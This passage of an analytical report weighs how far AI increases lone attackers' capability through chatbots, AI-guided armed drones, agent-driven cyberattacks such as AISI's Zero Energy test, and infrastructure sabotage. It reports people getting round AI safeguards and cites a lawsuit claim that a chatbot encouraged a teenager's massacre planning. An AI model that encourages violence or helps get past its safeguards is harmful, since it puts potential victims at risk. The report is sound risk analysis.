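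Tech Against Terrorism's results support part of this. The models refused most questions about explosives but only a third of those about getting guns, so they do seem to have been trained to refuse questions about the most recognisable dangers. Brobst doesn't dwell on the remedy's drawback, which is that hunters, novelists, museum curators and people with 3D printers also ask about weapons, and a chatbot can't easily tell them from an attacker.

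The two sides agree that AI makes known information quicker to find and easier to use, but they disagree about how many deaths will follow. Terrorist attacks killed 57 people in Western countries in 2025. If AI raised that by 20%, about 11 more people would die each year, which would fit a forecast of modest gains and be almost impossible to detect in the statistics. Brobst fears the kind of jump that would come from one additional attack as deadly as the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, about three times the 2025 total.

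So far, the cases fit the modest forecast better. The attackers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs killed nobody but themselves, and the Delhi cell did not get its people or materials from a chatbot. But there is now plenty of evidence of AI use in the Boko Haram interviews and the Tumbler Ridge logs, so the sceptics' complaint about a lack of demonstrated use is out of date. How much AI changed the results is still speculative.

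Nearly all of this argument is about competence, but the Tumbler Ridge case suggests that propensity may matter as much. If the plaintiffs are right, a teenager spent more than a year describing a massacre to a chatbot that often treated it as a reasonable ambition. Other people in her state of mind may have taken a chatbot's advice to get help. No list of cases includes them, so nobody knows whether chatbots have so far made attempts more or less common.

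## What does AI add to a cheap armed drone?

A small camera drone costs a few hundred dollars, and most buyers can fly one without any training. Fishman expects attackers to add AI to such drones within a few years. How much difference AI would make depends on what people have already managed to do with drones flown by hand.

### Armed drones without AI

*The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, compares 22 drones that the Chinese company DJI sold between 2013 and 2024. Many cost less than $1,000. Nearly all could lift a couple of hundred grams, but only 12 could lift a little over half a kilogram. A delivery model costing about $17,000 could lift 40 kilograms. Over the same period, the maximum distance between pilot and drone grew from one kilometre to 20 in ideal conditions. So a person could already attack from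 far away without AI.

The article cites researcher Håvard Haugstvedt's count of 1,122 incidents in which non-state actors used armed drones between 2006 and 2023, 91% of them in the Middle East and North Africa. Annual incidents fell from 252 in 2017, when the Islamic State was defending the cities of Mosul and Raqqa, to 35 in 2018, then rose to 265 by 2023.

The Islamic State dropped small munitions from ordinary commercial drones, but it had resources that a lone actor lacks. *On the Horizon* (Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025) describes a committee in charge of manufacturing, front companies that bought parts, and territory where the group could practise with little interference.

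Mexican cartels have used drones in much the same way. NCITE, a US government-funded research centre, counted 221 armed drone attacks in Mexico between 2021 and 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026). Only 27 of the attacks were fatal. They killed 77 people, or about one for every three attacks counted. Another Small Wars Journal article gives more than 260 incidents for 2023 alone, so NCITE's count must leave many out. If the missing attacks were mostly minor, the true average is lower.

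These drones can be deadly despite the low average. Mexico's army acknowledged in 2024 that cartel drones had killed soldiers, according to KEDT (2026), a Texas public broadcaster. In Colombia, an armed group attacked a police helicopter with a drone in August 2025, and at least a dozen officers died.

### Almost none of this was the work of one person

*The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, looks at extremists' use of drones away from the battlefield. It says the number of violent plots involving drones has risen sharply in five years, but gives no yearly figures or overall total. It names twelve cases, seven of them from 2021 or later.

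| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attackers used a drone only for scouting | 2 |
| A cult considered using a remote-controlled helicopter | 1 |
| Police made arrests before any drone attack | 6 |
| Somebody flew a drone at the target | 3 |

In the three cases where drones flew, none achieved what the attackers wanted. In 2018, an attack linked to military defectors used two drones carrying explosives but failed to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Iraq's prime minister survived a similar attempt in 2021. The third case was an attempted attack on a power station in Pennsylvania in 2020.

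Four of the six cases that ended in arrests centred on one person: an American who wanted to attack the Pentagon and the US Capitol in 2011, a British doctoral student who built a drone for the Islamic State, an Arizona teenager who planned to attack a Pride parade, and a man in Tennessee who planned to attack a substation. In the 2011 case, undercover FBI agents supplied the explosives.

*Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) adds plots from Indonesia, Turkey, Kuwait and elsewhere, and likewise finds that most failed. No lone actor on either list killed anybody with a drone. The worst attack on the lists is the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, in which the gunman scouted his targets with a drone before killing 51 people with firearms.

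Paterson and Khalil warn against treating this record of failure as a limit, which is fair. But the record is poor for a weapon that has been on sale for more than a decade, especially when people with knives and cars kill somebody most years.

### What the pilot does, and what AI can do instead

Someone flying an armed drone by hand watches live video from its camera. The pilot has to know where the drone is, find the target, and keep the drone pointed at it until the end, all of which requires a working link to the drone. Jamming, which drowns out a signal with radio noise, can ruin the attack by breaking that link or by hiding the satellite signals that tell the drone its position.

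AI can take over parts of this job. Soldiers in Ukraine now routinely use some of these functions, and ordinary shops sell weaker versions of several.

| Function | In the war in Ukraine | In commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellite signals | In use on both sides | Cameras help drones hover in place, but long routes normally rely on satellites |
| Recognising a target | In use on both sides | Many camera drones can follow a person or car that the user picks |
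| Finishing the flight without a radio link | In use on a large scale | Drones can fly a pre-set route or return home, but not pick out a target and attack it |
| Controlling several drones at once | Small groups reported, but no true swarms by early 2025 | Light shows use thousands of drones on planned paths |

To navigate, the drone's software compares landmarks in the camera's view, such as roads and rivers, with stored satellite pictures of the area. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes this method, citing Ukraine's defence ministry. On the final approach, other software searches the live video for military equipment and corrects the drone's course.

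That last function has spread fastest. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that only about 0.5% of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance, but that these were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank quoted in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

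Those reports are out of date. By July 2026, AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem for Ukrainian drone crews, first on short-range drones and then on ones that hit supply convoys far behind the front, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of one AI-guided model, the Hornet, in three months.

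It is less clear how often drones carry out an attack without an operator. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS and a constant link") that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. But in December, Kryzhanivska (2026) wrote in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without one. Both reports can be true, because a drone that can select its own target may still select poorly.

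Control of several drones is the least developed of the four. In a true swarm, the drones would coordinate with each other and adjust as things changed. In a light show, each drone follows a path that somebody planned in advance, which is how one company flew 5,000 drones together in 2024. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage quote the defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn as saying that the war had not produced a true swarm by the time they wrote, because people were still coordinating the drones.

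### Is a worse model good enough for a terrorist?

Fishman claims that a basic open-weight model could be good enough for a terrorist because terrorists have less reason than armies to avoid weapons that choose their own targets. An army has to worry that the weapon may hit the wrong thing, that an expensive system may fail, and that killing the wrong people has political and moral consequences. A terrorist who attacks civilians at random worries much less about hitting the wrong target or the consequences of doing so, and can use cheap equipment. Fishman accepts that such a model may achieve little against soldiers who hide and use jamming.

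Some of the evidence from Ukraine supports him. Kryzhanivska notes that the Russian systems run on cheap, widely available parts, including a small computer that costs about $100. The price of the computing clearly doesn't stop anyone. Civilians also don't camouflage themselves.

But Fishman's argument also implies that the less an attacker cares about whom the drone hits, the less AI adds. An attacker who is content to hit anyone in a crowd doesn't need software to recognise a target, because a crowd is easy to find and a person can steer the drone towards it. Recognition helps most when the attacker wants to hit one particular person or vehicle, but a crude model may not be good enough for that. Fishman's argument is strongest between these two cases, when an attacker wants to hit a certain kind of person and doesn't mind mistakes.

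Manually flown drones also work very well already. The Conversation's *High-tech drones are changing warfare*, published when human pilots still flew nearly all drones in Ukraine, cites estimates that drones caused as much as 70% of frontline casualties there. Armies achieved that partly by using so many drones. Ukrainian firms made 4.5 million small attack drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, so a unit whose first drone missed could send another. A lone actor with one drone can't, which is a reason to think better guidance would help.

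AI guidance would probably help less in an attack on civilians than the Ukrainian figures suggest, though, because much of its benefit in Ukraine comes from overcoming jamming, a defence that most civilian places don't have. To use invented numbers, suppose that jamming at the front cuts a human pilot's chance of a hit to 20%, and AI raises it to 70%, which is 3.5 times as high. At an outdoor market with no jamming, the same pilot might already have a 60% chance, and even perfect guidance could only improve that by two thirds.

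Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Russia put fibre-optic cables on its drones so that they didn't need radio. In an undated Euromaidan Press article, one industry figure said this had worked far better than AI targeting, and a soldier called AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles. Axe's account suggests that the technology has improved a lot since.

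### The parts that AI doesn't fly

Even a drone with perfect guidance needs a payload. Dass thinks that attaching a bomb to a drone is fairly simple but that making the bomb takes some skill and experimentation. Islamic State supporters have published detailed drone manuals since 2024, so a shortage of instructions is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The attacker also has to get the materials and test the result without being noticed, and a test flight with explosives is hard to hide.

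The guidance software is another obstacle for now. Paterson and Khalil think that AI navigation requires advanced programming, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test it. They worry more about 3D printing, which is cheap and easy to learn, although it improves the drone less. Programming may not remain an obstacle for long, because a chatbot or coding agent could do some of the specialist's work. Testing would still require a place to fly and real drones, some of which would crash.

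In another invented example, a lone actor has a 10% chance of getting explosives, a 30% chance of then assembling and testing everything without being caught, and a 60% chance of hitting the target. The overall chance of success is 1.8%. Perfect guidance would raise it to 3%, while a reliable supply of explosives would raise it to 18% without any AI in the drone.

Guidance also doesn't increase the size of the bomb a drone can carry. Dass says that most commercial drones can carry two to five kilograms, which looks high next to the DJI figures, but he still describes their lethality as limited. He expects the panic from an attack to outweigh the physical damage. Panic may be the attacker's aim, and it would probably be much the same whether a person or a program steered the drone.

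AI could still make attacks more common if people who fear capture would be willing to attack from a distance. But remote-controlled drones already make that possible, and very few people have used them this way. A drone that navigates by itself would let the attacker be farther away, or leave the area before it strikes. It seems unlikely that many people would attack only if they had this improvement. But Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage argue that terrorist use of drones has gone through long quiet periods broken by sudden bursts, and they expect the war in Ukraine to set off another burst.

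### Defences built for somewhere else

To stop a drone, defenders first have to detect it by radar, radio signals, cameras or sound. Then they have to jam it, take over its controls, catch it in a net or destroy it. No single system does all of this reliably, and most cost more than $100,000, according to *The Rising Threat*.

An army base or an airport can justify the expense of a counter-drone system, but a city has thousands of markets, schools, stations and festivals. Paterson and Khalil point out that each system protects only a small area and needs people to watch it constantly. Even military sites struggle to keep drones out. The pair cite about 350 drone intrusions over 100 US military installations in 2024. Most intrusions of this kind probably have nothing to do with terrorism, which makes defence harder because guards have to decide quickly whether a drone is attacking or belongs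 to a lost hobbyist.

The law limits defenders too. Jamming can disrupt other people's communications, and a drone that is shot down can hurt people when it falls, so many countries let only a few agencies do either. Some governments are now extending these powers. In December 2025 the United States gave state and local police new powers to protect certain sites, and Germany has moved to let its armed forces bring down drones over important infrastructure. But in September 2026, Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) quoted experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who still called the gap between the threat and the response "significant".

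Many drones had software that stopped them from flying in restricted areas, but DJI announced in November 2025 that it would replace those blocks with warnings. The change probably matters more for careless pilots than for terrorists, since a determined attacker could get round the blocks or build a drone without them. But it gives guards more stray drones to sort through.

Jamming is attractive near crowds because it doesn't involve firing anything, but it is much less effective against a drone that AI can guide without a pilot or satellites. Defenders would have to stop such a drone physically, which is harder to do safely above a crowd. If more civilian sites install jammers, autonomy will become more valuable to attackers, and the comparison with the front line in Ukraine will become closer.

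So far, though, lone attackers have failed for reasons that have little to do with these systems. Paterson and Khalil describe four cases of one person preparing an armed drone, and in all four the police intervened before any attack. AI in the drone does nothing to prevent police intervention, and the extra equipment and test flights might make it more likely.

### Floor or ceiling?

Autonomy has only slightly increased what an unskilled person can do with a cheap armed drone. Such a person can already fly a camera drone but lacks a working bomb. Autonomy would help them more if somebody sold a finished product that anyone could point at a target, or if the software became as easy to install as a phone app, but in either case they would still need a working bomb.

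AI could also increase the harm that a skilled lone attacker can do. Someone who can already make a bomb can fly only one drone at a time. Software that flew ten at once would remove that limit, and good target recognition would let the attacker reach well-guarded people they could never get near in person. Ten drones need ten times the explosives, so a truck would be a more efficient way to kill a large crowd. The drones would be much more useful for killing a head of government, or for hitting several places in the same minute, which until now has taken a group.

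Armed organisations will probably use AI-equipped armed drones before lone actors do, because they have the explosives, workshops and space to practise. For lone actors, the most likely change over the next few years is a small number of more capable attacks on chosen targets, with little effect on total deaths.

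## How much more can one person do in a cyberattack with AI?

A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so the attacker doesn't have to buy explosives, test them in a field or get near a guarded building. An AI agent can do much of the work itself, and the attacker usually loses little if an attempt fails. If AI makes individuals more dangerous anywhere, the effect should appear early in cyberattacks. But individuals could already do a great deal of damage with a computer without AI, so any increase has to be measured against a high baseline.

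### Hacking by individuals before AI

| Case | Who did it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | A graduate student | A program that copied itself disrupted about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | A former computing student in Manila | A malicious email attachment spread to millions of computers within days |
| Mirai, 2016 | Three men aged about 20 | A program took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, which could then flood websites with traffic |
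| Lapsus$, 2021–22 | A small group, mostly teenagers | Members broke into Microsoft, Nvidia, Uber and other large companies |

Some of this damage was accidental. Robert Morris, who wrote the 1988 worm, said he hadn't meant to harm anything, but a design mistake made it copy itself far too often. Mirai's creators were mainly trying to make money from hosting the video game Minecraft. One of them published the code, and other people used it in October 2016 to make Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day.

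A teenage member of Lapsus$ broke into the games company Rockstar while on bail in a hotel. A lack of tools does not seem to have held him back, since he used a phone, the hotel television and a streaming stick after the police had taken his laptop.

None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone, but cyberattacks can contribute to deaths. After criminals disabled a London blood-testing company in 2024, a hospital trust concluded that a delayed test result was one of several factors in a patient's death. States have carried out the costliest attacks. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, according to the White House.

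Most attackers have never needed Robert Morris's skill, because they can use tools that other people have made. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how the market for these tools grew. In the 1980s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own. By the 1990s, beginners were running other people's programs with little idea of how they worked. The sellers of those programs then found that customers needed a lot of help, and that renting out a complete service with support paid better. Today one group may specialise in breaking into networks and sell that access to another group, which extorts the victims.

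A person with no skill and a little money could already buy a cyberattack without AI. The uplift from AI is what it adds to that, which may be very little for simple attacks.

### Why haven't terrorists done it?

Nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. The closest apparent exception came in April 2015, when hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted messages in the name of a "CyberCaliphate", but investigators later blamed a group linked to Russian military intelligence. In a dangerous but non-destructive attack the same year, a hacker from Kosovo stole the personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials and gave them to the Islamic State, which published them as a list of targets.

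Lack of skill explains part of this. People who can break into a well-defended network are scarce, and they can earn a good living legally. But a terrorist group could have rented a simple attack for less than the price of a rifle, and groups with money could have hired someone to carry out a harder one. Some criminals would refuse such a customer, because helping terrorists attracts much more police attention than helping fraudsters.

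The other likely reason is that groups have too little interest in cyberattacks. A bombing kills people and leads to funerals and television coverage, while a broken computer system looks much like an ordinary fault and the victim can usually repair it. This fits the preference for simple, dependable weapons that Byman and Subrahmanian describe.

AI reduces the skill needed for cyberattacks, so if a lack of skill has kept terrorist groups from launching them, we should expect such attacks to appear over the next few years. If the groups prefer bombs, AI will change little unless it makes it much easier to launch attacks with visible physical effects, such as attacks on power or water supplies.

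Terrorists are a small part of the cyber threat, though. Violent attacks are rare mainly because few people want to commit them, but this limits cyberattacks much less. People break into computers for money, status, revenge or fun. They don't have to see anyone get hurt, and they may be out of reach of the police in the victim's country. When there are already many willing attackers, a tool that makes each of them more effective increases the harm straight away.

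### What solitary attackers have done with AI

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a cybercriminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and extort them. The victims included hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. If 17 victims had each paid the lowest demand, the hacker would have made about $1.3 million, but the number who paid isn't public.

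Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what would once have taken a team. He was describing "a sophisticated actor", according to OODA Loop, which quotes his interview with The Verge. On that account, AI let a capable criminal attack more victims. The case is weaker evidence about what a beginner could do, though people often cite it as proof that AI turns beginners into hackers.

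Amazon's case, from February 2026, involved a less skilled attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker got into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network, in 55 countries, or about 15 a day. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports that Amazon described the attacker as a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited technical ability and no link to any state-backed group.

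The attacker found no new flaws. Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) reports that the owners had left the devices exposed with weak passwords, and that the attacker achieved little against better-defended networks. Somebody without AI could have broken into any one of those firewalls, but one unskilled person would have found it hard to break into 600 in under six weeks and make sense of the networks behind them.

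Working at this scale can make up for carelessness. As a hypothetical example, if an agent lets a hacker attempt 20 break-ins a month instead of two, but the success rate falls from 50% to 20%, the number of victims still rises from one a month to four.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, Alexander Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used agent software that security professionals had built to test clients' defences. They combined it with cheap open-weight models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. One such program was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use that program, so not all of these attackers are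 individuals.

The NCSC observed that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Yet it also called the result "an uplift in capability", because the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from each failure immediately and cost little to run. Both can be right, because an attacker who can check far more systems for known weaknesses will break into more of them, even without new techniques.

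It is unclear whether the total number of attacks has risen. In early November, officials had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws that software companies were finding, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026). If the same criminals have just switched tools, attacks that use AI could rise sharply while the total barely changes. The two reports are also only three weeks apart, which is a short time in which to detect a change.

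### A less dramatic view from the criminals' forums

Companies choose which cases to publish, and a case in which AI made no difference is less newsworthy. Hughes, Collier and Thomas instead studied what criminals wrote. They used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years, to look for signs that AI had changed who could commit cybercrime or how they did it.

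The paper begins with two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese science-fiction series, somebody sells a set of AI agents that does the work of a whole criminal gang, and one customer can run it. In "vibercrime", chatbots make it somewhat easier to write criminal software, but the cybercrime business stays much as it was.

They found something closer to vibercrime, and rather less than that for beginners. Criminals were very interested in AI, but it had not significantly lowered the skill needed to get started. People who could already program used it for dull jobs, such as finding errors or looking up a command. Beginners had little use for it, because a ready-made program that works is better than a new one they would have to debug. AI had made the most difference in businesses that were already highly automated, such as fake social media accounts, manipulation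 of search results and some romance scams. AI companies' safeguards also seemed to be hindering criminals.

Hughes and colleagues also doubt that a chatbot can replace a hacking teacher. Many newcomers join these forums as much for company and belonging as for knowledge, and a chatbot offers less companionship. Gwern made a similar claim about terrorists, but it seems more convincing here because the researchers could read what the newcomers wrote.

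This is the best evidence that claims of a revolution were premature, but it has two limits. First, the study appeared in March 2026, before the year's largest improvements, and was still being finished while the person who broke into 600 firewalls was active. Second, forum data mostly covers people who use forums. Someone who gets all the help they need from an agent has less reason to ask strangers for advice or buy a program from them, so a hacker who works entirely alone could be nearly invisible in this data.

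AI models are improving so quickly that measurements of their cyber capabilities soon go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, revising its November estimate of eight months. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the older rate. Newer models then exceeded the February estimate as well.

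### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network without any human help. The network, called Zero Energy, is modelled on that of a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

In earlier tests of this kind, the designers planted a weak spot for the model to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, so they had no solution in mind. The models received only a goal.

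| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts appear in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate can't plausibly be low, but it could still fail sometimes. A model that succeeded 80% of the time would have about a 7% chance of twelve successes in a row.

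AISI was most interested that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier tests. This goes beyond the cases from earlier in the year, in which attackers used AI to repeat well-known methods very quickly. The change was also rapid. The first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

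Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists most of them:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking.
- The network had automatic protection, but no security staff who could notice an intruder and respond.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
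- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, and one of its usual protections was off for technical reasons.

The models had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an intruder who already had a foothold inside the network. This extra access matters a good deal, because it means the test measures what a model can do inside a network more than its ability to break in. AISI plans to test the two separately. Criminals can buy a foothold from a specialist, so the head start is not too unrealistic for anyone with the money and contacts.

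The lack of security staff may also be a smaller concession than it sounds. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, August 2026) described an exercise in which US government testers broke deep into two organisations that run essential services. Only one security team detected the intrusion. Two organisations are far too few to give a rate, but if organisations like these can miss an intruder, a local council or dental practice with no security team is unlikely to do better.

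However, the NCSC finds that the agents criminals now use are "noisy", so anyone watching for them can easily detect them. Zero Energy could not show whether the Astra models would be quieter, because nothing penalised them for making noise. It also could not show whether they would do well on the sprawling, badly documented networks that most companies have, which offer more ways in but are also harder to navigate.

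During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests, as Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords. This suggests that real systems are often easier to enter than carefully built simulations, even if they are harder to map.

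### Could a member of the public do the same?

Simply asking the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra probably would not give one person the hacking performance that AISI measured. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on hacking help than the version AISI had tested, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to security professionals it has approved, and it monitors them.

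OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. However, attackers will try things that the company didn't think of.

Persistent users can get round safeguards, as the GAO's testers did to obtain plans for physical attacks, but a written plan takes only one successful conversation. Here, the agent has to work for around 15 hours, and the company can monitor it throughout. A single refusal or suspension during that time could end the attack, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers high-risk. A hacker can open another account or split the work into innocent-looking pieces, but doing that well takes skill, so the safeguards probably protect best against the unskilled people whom AI would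 otherwise help most.

AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is what matters most for this question. A skilled hacker might have broken into Zero Energy without AI, but more slowly and at greater cost, so the uplift would be the time and money saved. A beginner would have had practically no chance without AI, so the uplift would be close to infinite in the sense that Vaccaro and colleagues use. No one has run a trial to measure this by having beginners and experts attack the same network with and without the model.

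If the safeguards failed, the cost of using the model would stop very few people. At the median price, attacking 100 networks of this kind would cost about $17,000 in model use. A criminal who demanded $75,000 from each victim would need only one in 400 to pay to cover that cost. The model also works through the night, without an accomplice who might boast, demand a larger share or talk to the police.

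Open-weight models are the most obvious way around the safeguards, because people can run them without an account that a company could suspend. They are slightly less capable than the best closed models. AISI found in 2025 that they were six to ten months behind on cyber tasks, and its later tests found a narrower gap. The Decoder puts the gap at about four months. If that gap held, anybody could download a model with roughly GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in the first half of 2027. However, AISI warns that its measurements came before the largest jumps in capability of 2026 and can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

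OpenAI calls this level of ability "Critical", meaning that a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI considers its results to support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models at that level. The rating describes what the models can do, but a lone attacker's chance of success depends on how much of that ability the attacker can access.

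### Nine scenarios and a warning about the numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from December 2025, uses an AI model's test scores to try to estimate how much damage attackers would do with it. The researchers, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI or at universities, chose nine kinds of attack, ranging from a hobbyist tricking companies with fake messages to hacking by a state's spies. The nine include ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

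For each kind of attack, the researchers estimated the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. They calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of getting through each necessary stage. They based their estimates for attacks without AI on records of past attacks and experts' advice.

The researchers then estimated the same quantities for attackers with AI. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts answered questions like "If a model can solve this test problem, what is the attacker's chance of getting through this stage?" They gave a range of uncertainty with each answer, discussed where they disagreed, and answered again. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken a lot of experts' time, so the researchers used language models to simulate experts' estimates, and a human expert checked these for implausible values. Finally, a computer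 repeatedly drew random values from all the estimates to produce a range of likely losses.

AI increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. Expected losses rose further when the researchers assumed a model that could solve every problem in both tests they used. Models have improved so much since then that this second set of estimates probably fits the present better than the first.

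The researchers left out attacks for which they expected AI to make little difference, so "seven out of nine" doesn't describe cyberattacks in general. Of the nine kinds of attack where they expected AI to help, it didn't yet help in two.

The scenarios are also mostly about groups and states. Only one concerns hobbyists, and two concern the next level up. The researchers excluded hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic. That was reasonable for a model of 2025's risks, but it means the study provides little evidence about whether AI could make such attacks realistic.

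The researchers advise against using the model's exact numbers to make decisions. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of getting through a stage. That is a serious weakness for anyone studying lone actors, who would most like to know how many new attackers AI brings in. The simulated experts often predicted smaller increases in these quantities from AI than the human experts did, and they were more confident. I wouldn't give their confidence much weight. The model is more useful for showing where experts disagree than for predicting next year's losses.

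### Faster patches and slow updates

Defenders are using the same models. Software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. If a company finds a flaw first and fixes it, attackers can't use it against customers who install the fix, called a patch.

Publishing a software patch tells attackers that there was a flaw to fix, and many customers don't install the patch for weeks. AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit the flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this time falls from 30 days to one. A large company that installs patches after two days used to be protected before attackers were ready, but is now exposed for one day. A small clinic that installs them after 60 days was exposed for 30 days and is now exposed for 59.

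| Organisation | Days exposed, no AI | Days exposed, attackers have AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | 0 | 1 |
| Small clinic | 30 | 59 |

If the large company uses AI to install patches within hours, its exposure goes back to zero. The clinic's stays at 59 days, and it now has many more patches to install because software companies are finding many more flaws. AI can therefore make the best-defended organisations safer and the worst-defended ones less safe. A lone attacker who only wants money will go after the clinic.

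Many small organisations are better protected than this suggests, because they keep their email and files with a large cloud company that installs the patches for them, and most phones and laptops update themselves. The clinic in the example is most exposed through equipment that it runs itself and nobody is in charge of. The owners of the 600 firewalls seem to have been in that position, although patches wouldn't have fixed their weak passwords.

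Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Defenders can't yet trust an AI system to act alone on their networks. This asymmetry seems real, because a criminal whose agent crashes a victim's server can move on to the next victim, while a hospital whose agent crashes a server has caused the outage it was trying to prevent.

After the Zero Energy result, the agency advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The agency also thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen so far. This is encouraging for organisations with a security team, but small organisations have had the same advice for years and many have not followed it.

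AISI regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In four months, a software company can search its products for flaws with the best closed models and fix what it finds, but some customers will not have installed the fixes by then unless updates are automatic.

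## Can one person sabotage infrastructure, and does AI help?

To cut off water or electricity, a person has to damage the equipment on site or take control of the computers that run it. A hacker who breaks into a water company's office network can steal its files, but the pumps may keep running. Sabotage on site can take little skill, while sabotage through computers has usually taken inside knowledge or a team of state hackers, so AI could make more of a difference there.

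### Sabotage on site

| Attack | Customers who lost power | Time to repair | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | None | 27 days | Unknown |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | More than 45,000 | About four days | Unknown |
| Berlin, September 2025 | About 50,000 | About two and a half days | Anonymous anarchists claimed it |
| Berlin, January 2026 | About 47,000 | Four to five days | The far-left Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") claimed it |

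At Metcalf, near San Jose, attackers did more than $15 million of damage to a substation, a site that links power lines and changes their voltage. The power company rerouted electricity around it, and nobody lost power.

The substation shooting in Moore County did more harm. WYSU (2022), a public radio station, reported that the power company expected to finish repairs on the fourth day, earlier than it had first forecast, while the local Sandhills Sentinel (2023) reported that the outage lasted five days. One woman died after the outage affected her oxygen treatment. Detectives followed hundreds of leads, but *Moore County substation shooting attack still unsolved 3 years later* (George, 2025) reported that they had no new ones.

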